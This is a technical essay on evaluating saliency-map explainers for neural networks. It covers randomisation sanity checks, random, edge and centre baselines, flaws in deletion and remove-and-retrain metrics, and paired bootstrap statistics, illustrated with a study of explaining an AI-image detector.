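On real texts, an explainer can score above chance just by favoring certain positions. Suppose that news reports have five sentences, and that a classifier relies on the first sentence in 60% of reports and on each of the others in 10%. An explainer that picks sentences with these same probabilities, regardless of their content, will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 40% of the time, twice the chance level of 20%. Its average map ranks the first sentence highest. Used as a baseline, this map always picks the first sentence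 and is right in 60% of reports, so it outperforms the explainer.

The average map has to come from both the same explainer and the same model. On the sequences of varied punctuation, plain gradients had a distance of 0.44 for BERT but 0.05 for ModernBERT. It is also hard to tell how much of a preference comes from the explainer. A model trained on random labels may itself be more sensitive to its first token, in which case a faithful explainer would favour that token too. Kamp and colleagues argue that some of the preference must come from the explainers, because they disagree about the same model. But explainers measure different things, such as the effect of changing a word slightly or of removing it, so they could disagree without any of them being biased.

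The preferences were weaker on real text. The researchers trained the models to detect statements about cause and effect in groups of three sentences, shown in all six possible orders. Explanations of BERT gave slightly more importance to the last sentence, even though the reordering should have cancelled out any effect of position.

### Does the outcome depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues blamed explainers for a peculiarity of the datasets they used. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit. A trained network relies on the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the image contains nothing else. The correct maps for the two networks are therefore similar, and this similarity is not evidence against the explainer. Much the same may apply to ImageNet photographs with a single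 centred object.

They tested this by designing tasks in which the two networks should attend to different things:

- They removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the removal. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave a clearly different map for this network than for a random one.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify.
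- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended only on the espresso. The trained network's map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks. So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, which refutes the claim that its maps never depend on the model. But the evidence consists of example maps, and it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an ordinary ImageNet classifier. If the map for an ordinary photograph would look the same with random weights, the user learns little about training from it, whatever the cause.

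Yona and Greenfeld don't reject the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. Their results suggest testing explainers on photographs with at least two objects, only one of which determines the label. A tie with the randomised network on such photographs would be much stronger evidence against an explainer than a tie on MNIST.

### Can noise pass the test?

Some developers have treated a large change under randomisation as a goal. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), for example, presents a modified version of input times gradient whose maps change much more than the original's. But a map can also change a lot because it is mostly noise.

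Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. Part of its formula compares the variation within two patches, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. If the two maps are independent noise, the covariance is 0 and the expression is about 0.01, which is nearly perfect on a test that rewards low similarity. If the maps share some structure and have a covariance of 0.02, the expression is about 0.51. Random scores would therefore beat an explainer that correctly marks the same object in both maps.

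They also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the grass should score low both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights have at most about a 6% chance of letting the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one (calculated from their formula). In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer may hardly alter the output. In a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated after such a change.

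This would explain why the two kinds of test give conflicting results. In experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation changed less than plain gradients under randomisation but did clearly better in a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred copies. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion test is imperfect because it feeds the network unnatural images. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map depends on the weights, not for ranking the explainers that pass.

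Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the input, for both the original and the randomised network, before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't preserve the structure of the map. The other repair drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

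$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here, $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the randomised network. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. Random scores have about the same entropy before and after the network is randomised, so their result should be close to zero.

Both repairs changed the results somewhat. Averaging made gradient-based explainers look worse and narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between explainers from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. With the entropy version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Random scores did worse than in the original test, though in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP.

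Hedström and colleagues also rated each version's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. At least one of the repairs beat the original test in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of explainers. But the repaired versions scored only 0.53 to 0.74, against 0.52 to 0.69 for the original, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

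Another weakness of the entropy version is that its histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are. If randomising the network moved a highlighted region from the dog to the sky without changing its shape, the entropy would stay the same, and an explainer that had responded strongly to the change would score zero.

Using the randomised network's map as the baseline in a deletion or localisation test largely avoids the problem with noise. A noisy explainer produces very different maps for the trained and random networks, but neither map should score higher on average, so the explainer fails to beat its baseline.

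## Checking the metric with maps that should fail

When an explainer loses to a baseline, the fault may lie in the metric. Suppose a deletion test compares nine explainers with an edge map, and the edge map comes second. Eight explainers have lost to a map that ignores the model, but this says little about them if the test favours edge maps whatever the network relies on. A win is also hard to interpret, because an explainer whose maps resemble edge maps would share the advantage. Researchers should therefore test the metric before using it to judge explainers:

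1. For each metric and each baseline, write down where the baseline ought to rank among the explainers, and why.
2. Run everything on the same images, with more than one network, dataset and fill value.
3. Compare the ranks with the predictions. Drop any metric that ranks a baseline far from its expected place, or report which baseline it favours and don't use it to judge explainers with similar maps.

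The predictions have to be made before running the metric because almost any rank is easy to explain afterwards. If a centre map does well, we can say that objects tend to be in the middle of the image, and if it does badly, we can say that the map ignores the network.

### Fourteen metrics and three baselines

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) ran such a check on 14 metrics. They scored three baselines (random scores, a Sobel filter and a centred Gaussian) alongside nine explainers, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and RISE. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 with another ResNet-50.

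| Metrics | What they measure | Expected ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for faithfulness | whether the output depends on the high-scored parts | all three baselines low | no metric ranked all three low throughout |
| 3 for robustness | whether the map stays the same when the image changes slightly | Gaussian first, Sobel and random low | two as expected, but the third ranked Sobel among the best |
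| 3 for complexity | whether the map is concise | Gaussian low, no prediction for the others | as expected |
| 2 for randomisation | whether the map changes with the network's weights or the class explained | Sobel and Gaussian low | as expected, but random maps could rank well because they always change |

A high rank for a baseline usually indicates a fault in a faithfulness metric, but not always in a robustness metric. The Gaussian never changes, so it should rank first for robustness. Two of the six faithfulness metrics were deletion tests: pixel flipping, which removes pixels, and selectivity, which removes patches. Both gave random maps good ranks on ResNet-50. Another faithfulness metric measures how consistently the output rises as features are restored in order of increasing importance. It ranked the Gaussian best or worst, depending on the dataset. On VGG-16, all the maps had similar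 average ranks, so the faithfulness metrics barely distinguished the explainers from noise.

A centred Gaussian often covers the object in an ImageNet photograph, so it may rightly rank above a poor explainer. Stassin and colleagues therefore expected too much of the metrics when they reasoned that all three baselines should rank low because none is designed to find the pixels that matter. Random scores don't depend on where the object is, so their good ranks are the more serious finding.

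### Why scattered noise can score well

The top-scored pixels of a random map are scattered across the image, and removing scattered pixels can do more damage than removing one compact region. Convolutional networks begin by sliding small filters over the image. If a filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, changing one pixel affects its output at nine positions. Removing 16 isolated pixels therefore affects 144 positions, while removing a 4 by 4 square affects only 36. Each isolated pixel turned black also adds sharp edges to the image. The network's output can collapse even when a person can still clearly see what the image shows.

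This would explain why the ResNet-50 of Hooker and colleagues misclassified almost every picture after a random 90% of the pixels were removed, yet did well when retrained on such pictures. With retraining, the effect of shape reverses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* compares two ways of removing the same share of each picture in a set of bird photographs. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent.

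| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither removal rule uses the network or the picture. But a retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, though not a bird hidden behind a rectangle. Lower accuracy counts as better in this test, so the rectangle appears to be by far the better explanation.

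Deletion without retraining tends to favour scattered maps, and remove-and-retrain favours compact ones. Blurring a map also changes its scores on tests without retraining. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), it worsened the deletion score and improved the insertion score. A metric check should therefore include at least two random baselines, one scattered and one made of blobs. If their scores are far apart, the metric is sensitive to shape, and an explainer should be compared with the random baseline that its maps resemble.

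### A better retraining score from a map with less information

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also proves that processing a map without using the model can improve the map's score. Such processing can't add information about the model, by the data processing inequality, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map.

The proof uses images with two pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct label is the value of the left pixel. One can read the example as a comparison of two networks, where network A relies on the left pixel and network B, which has learned nothing useful, relies on the right one. A faithful explainer gives the pixels scores of 2 and 1 for network A, and 1 and 2 for network B. The researcher removes the top-scored pixel from every image and trains a new network:

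- For network A, the left pixel is gone, so the new network can only guess and is right 50% of the time.
- For network B, the left pixel remains, so the new network is right 100% of the time.

If the researcher replaces the left score with the sum of both scores, and the right score with slightly less than the sum, the scores become 3 and just under 3 for both networks. The researcher then always removes the left pixel, and accuracy is 50% every time. The processed map does better on the metric for network B and the same for network A, although it no longer depends on the network.

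To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers either blurred maps from several explainers or replaced each value in the maps with the highest value nearby. They made 81 comparisons for each method, across three datasets and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the test score in 76 comparisons, and using the highest nearby value improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce information leaking through the shape of the removed area.

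These counts are weaker evidence of a flaw than the proof suggests. Blurring can't add information, but it can make existing information easier to use. If a gradient map has speckles all over a dog, blurring joins them into a region that may be a better guide to what the network used. The random rectangle is stronger evidence, because it had no information to bring out.

The underlying problem is that remove-and-retrain measures how much the removed pixels reveal about the label, and the original network may have relied on other pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the test's all-or-nothing removal of individual pixels. It proposes shifting the whole image in the direction given by the map and using an image generator to make the result look natural. This might reduce the effect of shape, but the score still comes from a retrained network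 rather than the original.

### How the fill value reorders explainers

Without retraining, the result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Stassin and colleagues repeated their faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random fill. They compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, where $(1-\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs of maps that two rankings put in opposite orders. For pixel flipping, $\tau$ was sometimes below 0.2, so changing the fill reversed the order of more than 40% of the pairs. For selectivity, it stayed above 0.85. But a stable metric can still be wrong, since selectivity also ranked random maps highly on ResNet-50.

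Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested up to 11 fills on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using over 20,000 explanations. The ranking of explainers in the deletion test changed greatly with the fill on both networks. They argue that this happens even with a linear model, where the correct explanation seems obvious. If pixel $i$ has brightness $x_i$ and weight $w_i$, replacing it with a fill value $c_i$ lowers the output by

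$$w_i\,(x_i - c_i).$$

The best order for removing pixels in a deletion test is from the largest drop to the smallest. With a black fill, $c_i$ is 0 and the drop is $w_i x_i$, which is the input-times-gradient score. If the fill darkens every pixel by the same amount, the drop is proportional to $w_i$, which is the plain gradient.

Suppose three pixels have brightness 10, 1 and 4 and weights 0.5, 3 and 1, so the output is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. Input times gradient removes the pixels in the order first, third, second. The plain gradient removes them in the order second, third, first. The table gives the mean output over the three removals, where lower is better.

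| Fill | Input times gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| Each pixel darkened by 1 | 9.83 | 8.17 |
| Each pixel brightened by 0.5 on average | 13.08 | 13.92 |

The last row is there because of a mistake in the paper. Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient is optimal when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel. Such noise brightens pixels by 0.5 on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so removing the largest weights first gives the worst possible score. Their proof would work for a fill that lowers every pixel by the same amount. Their broader conclusion still holds, because which explanation scores best still depends on the fill.

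Both maps are right about the model. Input times gradient gives the effect of turning a pixel black, while the plain gradient gives the effect of changing it slightly. The choice of fill partly determines which map scores higher on the test.

The insertion ranking looked more stable on the ResNet-50, but 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike the training data. The stability may therefore reflect how the network responds to such images. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't remove the dependence on the fill either.

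### A fill value made for the network

A good fill should remove the evidence without making the image unfamiliar to the network. Picard and colleagues measured both properties and found that the usual fills that do better on one do worse on the other. Gentle fills can leave a lot of evidence. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a classifier still recognised 26.4% of birds after the researchers blurred the whole bird, and 13.3% after they painted it grey. The bird's outline and surroundings may have been enough for the classifier to recognise it.

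An image generator can fill deleted regions with a plausible background, but this fails if the network relies on the background. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. When a deletion test removes the snow, the generator replaces it with new snow, so the classifier's output barely changes and a correct map gets a poor score.

Picard and colleagues therefore propose making one fill image for each network, to be used with every photograph. They search for an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output:

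$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here, $f_\ell$ gives the activations that enter the last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ (the inverse Fourier transform) adds wave patterns together to form the image. The search changes only the positions $\varphi$ of the patterns. Their strengths $r$ are fixed at the average for the dataset, which gives the image some of the texture of a photograph. The images differed greatly between networks. On the ResNet-50, this fill removed more evidence for a given degree of strangeness than the fixed fills did.

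That is a sensible improvement, but it doesn't validate the deletion test. An image that causes no activity by itself may still cause some when a patch of it sits next to a dog's ear, because filters also respond to the boundary. The search may also miss the best image. Most importantly, a better fill should make random maps rank lower and known correct maps rank higher, and the trade-off alone doesn't show that it does. Until someone shows this, it is safer to use several fills and report only the differences between explainers that hold for all of them.

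### When metrics disagree

An edge map's score can depend heavily on the order in which pixels are removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four explainers, a Sobel filter and random orderings on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They ran the usual deletion test and a reversed one, which removes the lowest-scored pixels first and should make the output fall slowly. The Sobel filter did poorly in the usual test but was among the best in the reversed one.

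One reason is that an edge filter gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Replacing these areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour also leaves a visible line, so the network's output falls more slowly than it should. Using random colours instead destroyed the edges more thoroughly, and the Sobel filter's score in the usual test improved.

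Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the maps in the same order across images. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the Sobel filter, whose consistently low rank had raised the agreement. The explainer with the best average score may therefore not be the best for a given image. The study covers a single small network, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

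Shanklin and colleagues argue that many of these metrics measure different things, because a map comes with no statement of what it is meant to show about the model. The disagreement could also mean that the metrics measure the same thing poorly.

An example with four features shows how three of these metrics can disagree. The output is 20 when all four are present and 0 when none are. Removing just one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Features 3 and 4 can largely replace each other, so removing both lowers the output by 19.

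| Map | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Output with only the marked features (higher is better) | Output without the marked features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks features 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| Marks features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| Marks features 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Even with no measurement error, each map scores best on a different criterion, so the right criterion depends on how people will use the explanation. In the United States, for example, lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. If the notice is meant to help applicants correct errors in their records, the criterion should give weight to the features whose correction would change the score most.

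This argument is persuasive for disagreements between real explanations, and it improves the first step of the procedure. An edge map may deserve a good rank for identifying pixels that the network can do without and a poor one for identifying pixels it needs. But the argument doesn't justify a metric that ranks random scores above a correct map, because random scores are right only by luck, whatever a map is meant to show.

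### A broken metric or a real signal

A baseline can rank high because the metric is broken, because the network uses the edges or positions that the baseline marks, or because the explainers are worse than the baseline. Telling these apart requires changing the data or the model so that the right answer is known.

A random map contains no signal, so if it scores as well as the explainers, either the metric is broken or the explainers are bad. Testing a map known to be correct settles which. Hooker and colleagues did this with artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. They removed features in the correct order, in random order and in reverse order, the worst possible. Without retraining, even the reverse order lowered accuracy fairly quickly. The fault clearly lay in the deletion metric, since a completely wrong ranking scored well on it. With retraining, accuracy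 in the reverse order held until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, whose reasoning can be read as a path of yes-or-no tests on individual pixels. They trained the trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images and scored the true explanations with four faithfulness metrics. The best metric was still 30% off the expected value for a perfect explanation, and they concluded that current metrics are too unreliable for real use.

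The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but the researchers had to choose how much importance to give each one. They based this on how well each test separated the training data, which need not match the test's effect on a particular output. A metric could therefore give an imperfect score because the supposedly perfect map had the wrong weights. A fairer test would check whether the metric ranks the true map above random, edge and centre maps, which is all that comparing explainers requires.

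To test a centre map, a researcher can paste the objects at random positions, train a new network on the altered pictures and run the metric again. If the map's score drops to that of a random blob of the same size, its earlier rank probably came from the position of the objects, and the researcher can keep the metric. If the map still beats most explainers and also beats a map of the pasted objects, the metric is probably at fault. To test an edge map, the researcher can make the label depend only on colour and use the same shapes in every class. Before scoring any maps, the researcher should change the colours and confirm that the network's predictions change too.

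A saliency map can mark pixels that predict the label even though the model doesn't use them. In the two-pixel example, the left pixel determines the label, so a map that always marks it describes the data correctly, and its score is justified in that sense. But the map is wrong as an explanation of network B. The check should therefore include a network that is known to ignore the obvious evidence.

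Researchers often check a metric only against random scores. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) evaluates two explainers, SHAP and LIME, on tables of house prices and wine quality. Their rank correlations on a faithfulness measure ranged from 0.29 to 0.71, compared with about 0 for random scores. The paper takes this as confirmation that the failures it found were not artefacts of the metric. The comparison shows that random scores do poorly on the metric. But a fixed list that puts the same features first for every house might also score well above 0, and unless such a list is tested, we can't tell how much of the 0.71 reflects an explanation of the individual prediction.

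## Scoring explainers against the best baseline, and reading small margins over chance

With a sound metric and a set of baselines, a researcher still has to decide whether an explainer has beaten them. A higher average isn't enough, because a small lead can come from a lucky choice of photographs, a lucky draw of random scores, or picking the best of many explainers. The following procedure guards against all three:

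1. Before scoring anything, write down the baselines, the metric, the fill values and the treatment of empty maps.
2. Score the explainer and every baseline on the same inputs with the same model, and subtract the baseline's score from the explainer's on each input. The average difference is the paired advantage.
3. Calculate an interval for the paired advantage by resampling whole groups of related inputs.
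4. Accept the explainer only if this interval lies above zero for every baseline.
5. If several explainers took part, correct for their number.
6. Report how far the explainer got from the best baseline towards the best achievable score.

Drug trials follow the same principle as step 1. In its guidance on trials with several outcomes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to specify every outcome and analysis in advance, and not to change the plan after learning who received the drug. A researcher who rejects the edge map as an unfair baseline after it has outscored the explainer is making the same kind of change.

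The list of baselines should include different kinds. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, for example, uses two edge filters and an untrained network. Random scores need several draws per input, because every explainer is compared with the same random map, and a map that happens to score poorly would make them all look better. The benchmark of gaze models described in *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (2018) averages over five random maps per picture.

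### The paired advantage

Suppose an explainer and a baseline get these scores on four photographs:

| Photograph | Explainer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The scores vary widely because some photographs are easier than others, but the differences are all similar. The four differences have a standard deviation of 0.041, so their mean of 0.10 has a standard error of only 0.02. If we treated the two columns as separate samples, the standard error would be 0.18 and the lead would look like noise.

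The variance of the differences shows where the gain comes from:

$$\sigma_D^2 = \mathrm{Var}(E) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(E,B)$$

$E$ and $B$ are the explainer's and the baseline's scores on the same input. The more closely the two scores rise and fall together, the more the last term subtracts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this formula to language models that had answered the same questions. Across 40 comparisons, the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one to detect the same gap.

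The formula also helps with planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage $\delta$ with a 95% interval, a researcher needs about

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent inputs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, an advantage of 0.02 requires 784 photographs and an advantage of 0.01 requires 3,136.

If a study's result is only just significant and the true advantage equals the observed one, a repeat with the same number of photographs has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance again. Kotawala gives the example of two language models that differed by 0.46 percentage points on about 10,000 questions. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049, and its exact version gave 0.054. With such a small margin, it is better to collect more data than to argue about which test to use.

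### Resampling whole groups

These formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but a test set may contain several edits of one photograph or several scans of one patient. Suppose it has 100 scenes with four near-identical photographs each, and the explainer's advantage is the same for all four but varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating the 400 photographs as independent gives a standard error of 0.01, while the correct figure is $0.2/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.02. An average advantage of 0.03 then appears to be three standard errors when it is one and a half.

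The grouped (or cluster) bootstrap avoids this mistake:

1. Put all related inputs in one group, such as a scene or a patient.
2. Draw as many groups as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the paired advantage over all the inputs in the drawn groups.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

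*RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about aerial videos, has twelve questions for each of 100 video pairs. Its bootstrap resamples whole pairs with all their questions, so it doesn't treat the 1,200 questions as independent. If the individual scores are no longer available, an interval can still be based on the number of groups. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives an interval for 670 language model answers based on the 52 prompts rather than the number of answers.

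*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that grouped intervals become accurate as the number of groups grows. With few groups, they can be misleadingly narrow. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports narrow intervals from only five datasets and warns that they reflect the similarity of the five results, not a large amount of evidence. The same caution applies to photographs from five hospitals, however many patients each hospital contributed.

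### More baselines need no correction, but more explainers do

Running more tests usually produces more false alarms, but step 4 needs no correction for the number of baselines because an explainer must beat all of them to be accepted. Suppose an explainer is better than random scores and the centre map but no better than the edge map. The researcher will wrongly accept it only if the 95% interval for the edge map comparison lies entirely above zero by chance, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The other two comparisons can't increase this risk, since they can only lead the researcher to reject the explainer. If the explainer were no better than two of the baselines, and the two comparisons were independent, both intervals would have to lie above zero by chance. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the probability of this as the square of the error rate, which here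 is 0.06%.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, used the idea to simplify the tests that a generic drug must pass.

The drawback is that good explainers fail more often. In the FDA's example, a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, so its chance of succeeding on both is 64%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a proposal to compensate by relaxing the threshold for each test. The FDA rejects this for drugs because it would weaken the evidence on each outcome. The same objection applies to explainers, since readers will want to know whether an explainer beat the edge map in particular. Adding photographs is a better remedy. Adding similar baselines reduces the chance of success less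 than the example suggests, because an explainer that beats one centre map will usually beat another of slightly different shape.

Each additional explainer tested increases the chance of a false win. The FDA calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% risk of a false win, have a 22% chance of producing at least one. For 17 tests, the chance is 35%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) calls for a correction in online experiments when one success among many is enough, but not when every test must succeed.

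The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of explainers. For 17 explainers, this makes each interval about 50% wider. To combine it with step 4, the researcher can apply it to each explainer's weakest result against any baseline.

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) objects that a claim about one hypothesis depends on the test of that hypothesis and needs no correction for the others. This argument holds for a hospital that already uses Grad-CAM and wants to know whether it beats the baselines, since it doesn't matter how 16 other explainers did. It doesn't hold for a laboratory that tests 17 explainers and publishes the winner, because the laboratory chose which claim to make based on the results.

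### Rescaled scores

An interval above zero shows that an advantage is probably real, but not whether it is large. A rescaled score puts the advantage in proportion:

$$R = \frac{\bar{E} - \bar{B}}{\bar{U} - \bar{B}}$$

$\bar{E}$, $\bar{B}$ and $\bar{U}$ are the average scores of the explainer, the best baseline and an upper reference, which stands for what is achievable. A result of 0 means that the explainer only matches the baseline, 1 means that it matches the upper reference, and a negative number means that it does worse than the baseline. XRAI's progress of 31% from the average mask to the U-Net, on the pneumothorax X-rays of Arun and colleagues, is a rescaled score:

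$$\frac{0.224 - 0.142}{0.404 - 0.142} \approx 0.31.$$

The upper reference can be a network trained for the task, as it is here, or a map known to be correct. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* calls such a map an oracle explanation and states that explainers should score between it and random scores. In a deletion test, a researcher can approximate the best order by removing, at each step, the patch that lowers the output most, though this takes many runs of the model.

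If the upper reference is barely better than the baseline, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. Dividing the averages, as in the formula, is therefore safer than averaging the ratios for individual photographs. The interval should come from recalculating the whole ratio in every bootstrap draw. *RAVEN-Bench* computes intervals for its derived scores this way rather than by subtracting the endpoints of separate intervals.

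### Seventeen maps against random scores

Kuturin and colleagues applied much of this procedure in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, published in July 2026. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, which people can use to claim refunds, and asked whether a saliency map could serve as evidence for its classifications. The detector combines an existing large image encoder, which they left unchanged, with a small network on top, the head, which they trained to tell real photographs from generated ones.

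The study compared 15 explainers, a centre map and an edge map with a random map, using 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region and 60 fully generated images. The deletion test filled deleted areas with blur and tracked the detector's score for "generated". A map passed if the 95% interval for its paired advantage over the random map lay above zero.

Twelve of the 15 explainers passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. The centre and edge maps passed on neither. The table shows some of the results, with intervals in brackets. Pixel average precision is for the region the tool was asked to edit.

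| Map | Deletion advantage, edited | Pixel average precision, edited | Deletion advantage, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 [0.148, 0.208] | 0.459 (five photographs) | 0.106 [0.071, 0.148] |
| Occlusion | 0.176 [0.139, 0.220] | 0.256 | 0.113 [0.062, 0.155] |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 [0.126, 0.197] | 0.360 | 0.078 [0.056, 0.100] |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 [0.124, 0.193] | 0.466 | 0.059 [0.026, 0.089] |
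| SmoothGrad | 0.128 [0.093, 0.176] | 0.197 | 0.069 [0.045, 0.096] |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 [0.088, 0.158] | 0.180 | 0.069 [0.048, 0.092] |
| Patch anomaly | 0.051 [0.029, 0.075] | 0.326 | 0.005 [−0.028, 0.038] |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 [0.019, 0.073] | 0.138 | 0.052 [0.024, 0.085] |
| Centre map | 0.037 [−0.055, 0.098] | 0.462 | −0.058 [−0.120, −0.002] |
| Edge map | 0.015 [−0.009, 0.040] | 0.380 | −0.037 [−0.085, 0.005] |
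| Random map | 0 | 0.170 | 0 |

Attention rollout multiplies the encoder's attention weights across layers to trace which patches feed into its output. Patch anomaly scores each patch by how much the encoder's representation of it differs from the average for the photograph. Pooling decomposition estimates each patch's contribution to the summary the encoder passes to the head. The region ensemble combines patch anomaly with two explainers that blur irregular regions of similar pixels. One of them, object region, blurs a single region at a time.

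### When one map passes and another fails

On the edited photographs, pooling decomposition beat the random map by 0.045 and patch anomaly beat it by 0.051, and both passed. The centre map's estimated lead over the random map was 0.037, but it failed, mainly because its interval is about three times as wide. The interval may be wider because some edits were in the middle of the photograph and others weren't. The two explainers' estimated leads over the centre map are only 0.008 and 0.014, so the fact that they passed and it failed is weak evidence that they are better.

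Kuturin and colleagues report no paired comparison with the centre map on this test. Their rule was to compare each explainer with the best of the three baselines, which they took to be the random map because neither of the others had clearly beaten it. On the edited photographs, however, the other two baselines both had higher estimates than the random map. If the rule had been to beat every baseline, they would have had to compare each explainer with the centre map too.

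Based on a rough estimate from the published intervals, a direct comparison would almost certainly be inconclusive for both pooling decomposition and patch anomaly. The interval widths imply standard errors of about 0.039 for the centre map and 0.014 for pooling decomposition. However closely the two results are correlated, the standard error of their difference can't be smaller than 0.039 − 0.014 = 0.025, which is about three times the lead of 0.008. For patch anomaly, the smallest possible standard error of the difference is about twice the lead.

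The standard error of a difference also can't be larger than the sum of the two standard errors. If two intervals don't overlap, the interval for their difference should therefore exclude zero. On the edited photographs, RISE, occlusion, attention rollout, the region ensemble and object region all have intervals entirely above those of the centre and edge maps, so these five explainers very probably beat all three baselines. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether the other seven that passed, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, do too. On the generated photographs, all eight that passed have intervals above those of both the centre and edge maps.

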